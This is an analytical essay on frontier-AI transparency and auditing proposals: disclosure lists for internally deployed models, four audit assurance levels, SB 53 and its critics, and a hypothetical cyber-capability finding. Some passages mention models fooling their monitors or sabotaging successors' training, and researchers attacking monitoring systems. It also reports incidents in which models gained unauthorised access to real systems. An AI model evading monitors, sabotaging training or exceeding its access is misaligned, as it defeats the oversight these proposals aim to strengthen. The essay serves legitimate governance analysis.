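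The boundary between the kinds of information is also unclear. A new method for making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so a developer could argue that rivals should not see it. Kolt and colleagues leave the definition open, but list sample items for cybersecurity and biology. They also propose legal protection for companies that report and penalties for false reports. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the scheme partly reflects what people at a developer thought companies could share.

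### A disclosure list for models used inside a company

The state laws require developers to summarize their assessments of the risks of using models internally, but barely specify what the summaries must contain. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer about any model they use for sensitive work such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models. This would include a model that the public can also use if it helped build its successor.

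Charnock and colleagues propose that developers explain how their internal models relate to their public ones and where the two differ sharply in ability, for example in hacking. Developers would also report scores on a few tests of AI research and the share of their internal computing power used to run the internal models. Officials could take a sudden rise in that share as a warning that AI research is speeding up. Because the rise could also prompt rivals to speed up, developers could publish approximate figures and give regulators the exact ones.

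The questions on usage cover what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If experts reviewed only 10 per cent of those changes, an error or deliberate sabotage by one model could easily carry over into the next. The figure would help an inspector but embarrass the company, and Charnock and colleagues think it may belong in a private report.

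For safeguards, developers would describe how they monitor the models and whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors. They would also report scores on tests of misbehaviour and of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. The public would receive only an outline, because details of a monitoring system could help an attacker evade it. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. His work supports giving outsiders access more than it supports asking companies to fill in a list.

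The governance questions cover:

- which uses the company prohibits;
- who can use the models;
- what rules and reporting channels staff have;
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- how it reviews its practices.

A company that must publish the answers might avoid examining its own practices too closely. It might also point to a competitor with weaker rules and decide that its own rules are good enough.

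If developers cannot report everything requested, Charnock and colleagues would have them start with four items: the behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public models, the safeguards, and human review of changes to training. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would publish an outline and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

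For now, though, developers would decide what goes in each version, so the public report could leave out the least flattering answers. To show that the list is practical, Charnock and colleagues cite similar information that companies have already published. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and they point to an assessment METR published in May 2026. For that work, METR had access to the strongest models that four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had in-house.

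### Four levels of audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more trust in independent auditors, who would examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others could rely on. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor was told by the company.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
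|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of black-box access to several versions of a model, word probabilities, and some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
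| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

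An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but the company could have a more dangerous model that the auditor never heard about. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff had followed the release procedure. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but might miss a secret training run.

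At AAL-3, auditors would also track how the company used its computing power. If it had 100,000 chips and its records accounted for only 80,000, they would ask how it used the other 20,000. AAL-4 is for cases where even determined cheating must not succeed, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, but that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and the top two levels possibly during 2027, if investment began soon. The summer pilot at OpenAI had some features of an AAL-2 audit but was much shorter. Illinois's auditors will have a right to the documents needed for an AAL-2 audit, but it is unclear whether they will have a right to access the model.

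Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Illinois officials, by contrast, may get only a redacted copy. Under the proposal, the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the company makes an important change to the model, because a finding can become misleading within days.

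They base the scheme on experience in fields such as financial auditing, aviation and arms control, and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work if governments required audits. They acknowledge the problem of auditors depending on the companies they audit, and call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Californian legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, has raised the same concern. Gujarat's reform, which paid auditors from a central fund, is one tested alternative.

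### Whether publication is enough

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues for light publication duties. The largest developers would publish a safety framework and a system card, with redactions, and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic would exempt smaller companies and suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, a fifth of the one California adopted.

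Anthropic argued that government standards would soon be outdated because testing methods change within months, and that published documents would meanwhile help policymakers decide whether stricter rules were necessary. The company offered no evidence that readers could detect a false certificate, so the proposal depends heavily on employees to report one.

Anthropic has since added voluntary outside checks, including METR's embedded evaluators. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later said it was planning an independent review with METR. These steps suggest Anthropic no longer considers its own documents enough, but its 2025 proposal would not require other developers to add such checks.

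Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers publication without verification inadequate. In its November 2025 critique of SB 53, the group argued that a developer could comply by publishing a framework stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a serious risk it discovered in a model already in use. An auditor could confirm that such a developer was telling the truth without making the public any safer.

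The group therefore wants a federal law to combine third-party audits with minimum standards, an agency that can update the rules, and emergency powers. Auditors would find problems and federal officials would act on them. The group's evidence is mostly the text of SB 53 and the 2025 California report's call for independent verification. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that a 2025 draft of SB 53 included third-party assessments, which the final law does not require.

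The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 is more favourable to the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules.

The effect of SB 53 depends largely on how much detail California expects in frameworks and how officials sort through incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say the state needs better evaluators, more information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates its own research. They respond to critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 is a first step, but this defence is reasonable only if further steps follow.

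Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries. According to the report, they completed their work on it before moving.

Eight days after the Carnegie report, Governor Newsom published recommendations that go much further than SB 53. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, one of Kolt's co-authors, was among the advisers. If the legislature agreed to these recommendations,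 California would adopt most of what Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing.

### A dangerous cyber finding under two designs

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the public a larger role. Written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047, it proposes telling the public when a developer first sees a major new capability. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, but it would publish a redacted safety case, an explanation of why its model should not cause a catastrophe. The two writers argue that people cannot make democratic decisions about technology they do not know exists.

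Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model against 50 well-defended computer networks built for the test. The model breaks into 30 of them, compared with two for the developer's best public model. The developer's framework classes this as a major new capability.

| Recipient | Kolt and colleagues | Foundation for American Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Nothing directly | Notice that a developer has reached the capability, possibly without its name; a redacted safety case |
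| Regulator | Test results, safeguards, and details of training data, hardware and software | The public documents, plus the developer's name if a federal agency issues the notice on its behalf |
| Auditor | Test results and safeguards, if the auditor qualifies as an independent expert | The public documents |
| Other developers | Test results and safeguards, if they contribute reports of their own | The public documents |

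Under Kolt and colleagues' design, a government cybersecurity agency could study the 30 successful attacks and ask for more tests. It would also receive a list of known weaknesses in the software the developer used to build the model, which would help it judge whether someone could steal the model. Under the foundation's design, officials would know that the capability existed but would need some other power to obtain the results. They could not block a release on the grounds that they found the safety case unconvincing.

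A hospital's IT manager who read the public notice could install overdue security updates that week. Under Kolt and colleagues' design, the manager would have to wait for officials to issue a warning. Criminals would learn little from the notice about how to carry out an attack, but rival developers might hurry in response to it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a large advance in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing the model, so a company can publish such a finding without publishing the method.

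The designs differ most in what they would share with other developers. Kolt and colleagues would give rivals detailed results to help them improve their own safeguards, while the foundation would give them no more than everyone else. Sharing the details creates more places from which they could leak. Either design could withhold the developer's name from rivals, but if there were only five frontier developers, each rival could narrow the source to four companies.

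Neither design ensures that anyone checks the figure of 30. If the true number were 45, every recipient could be working from the same false report. Kolt and colleagues suggest that approved auditors could help detect misreporting, but do not specify what access those auditors would have. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the attacks with the model's safeguards removed.

Both designs also omit the maintainers of the software that the model broke into. Bommasani and colleagues propose disclosing a weakness first to those who can fix it and then more widely. Either design could include this early notice.

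The remaining disagreement is over who decides whether to warn the public. Under Kolt and colleagues' design, officials would decide. They might have good reason to wait until companies had repaired their systems, but they might also want to keep the capability secret so that their own intelligence agencies could use it. Under the foundation's proposal, the developer would have to give notice as soon as it saw the result, whatever officials preferred.
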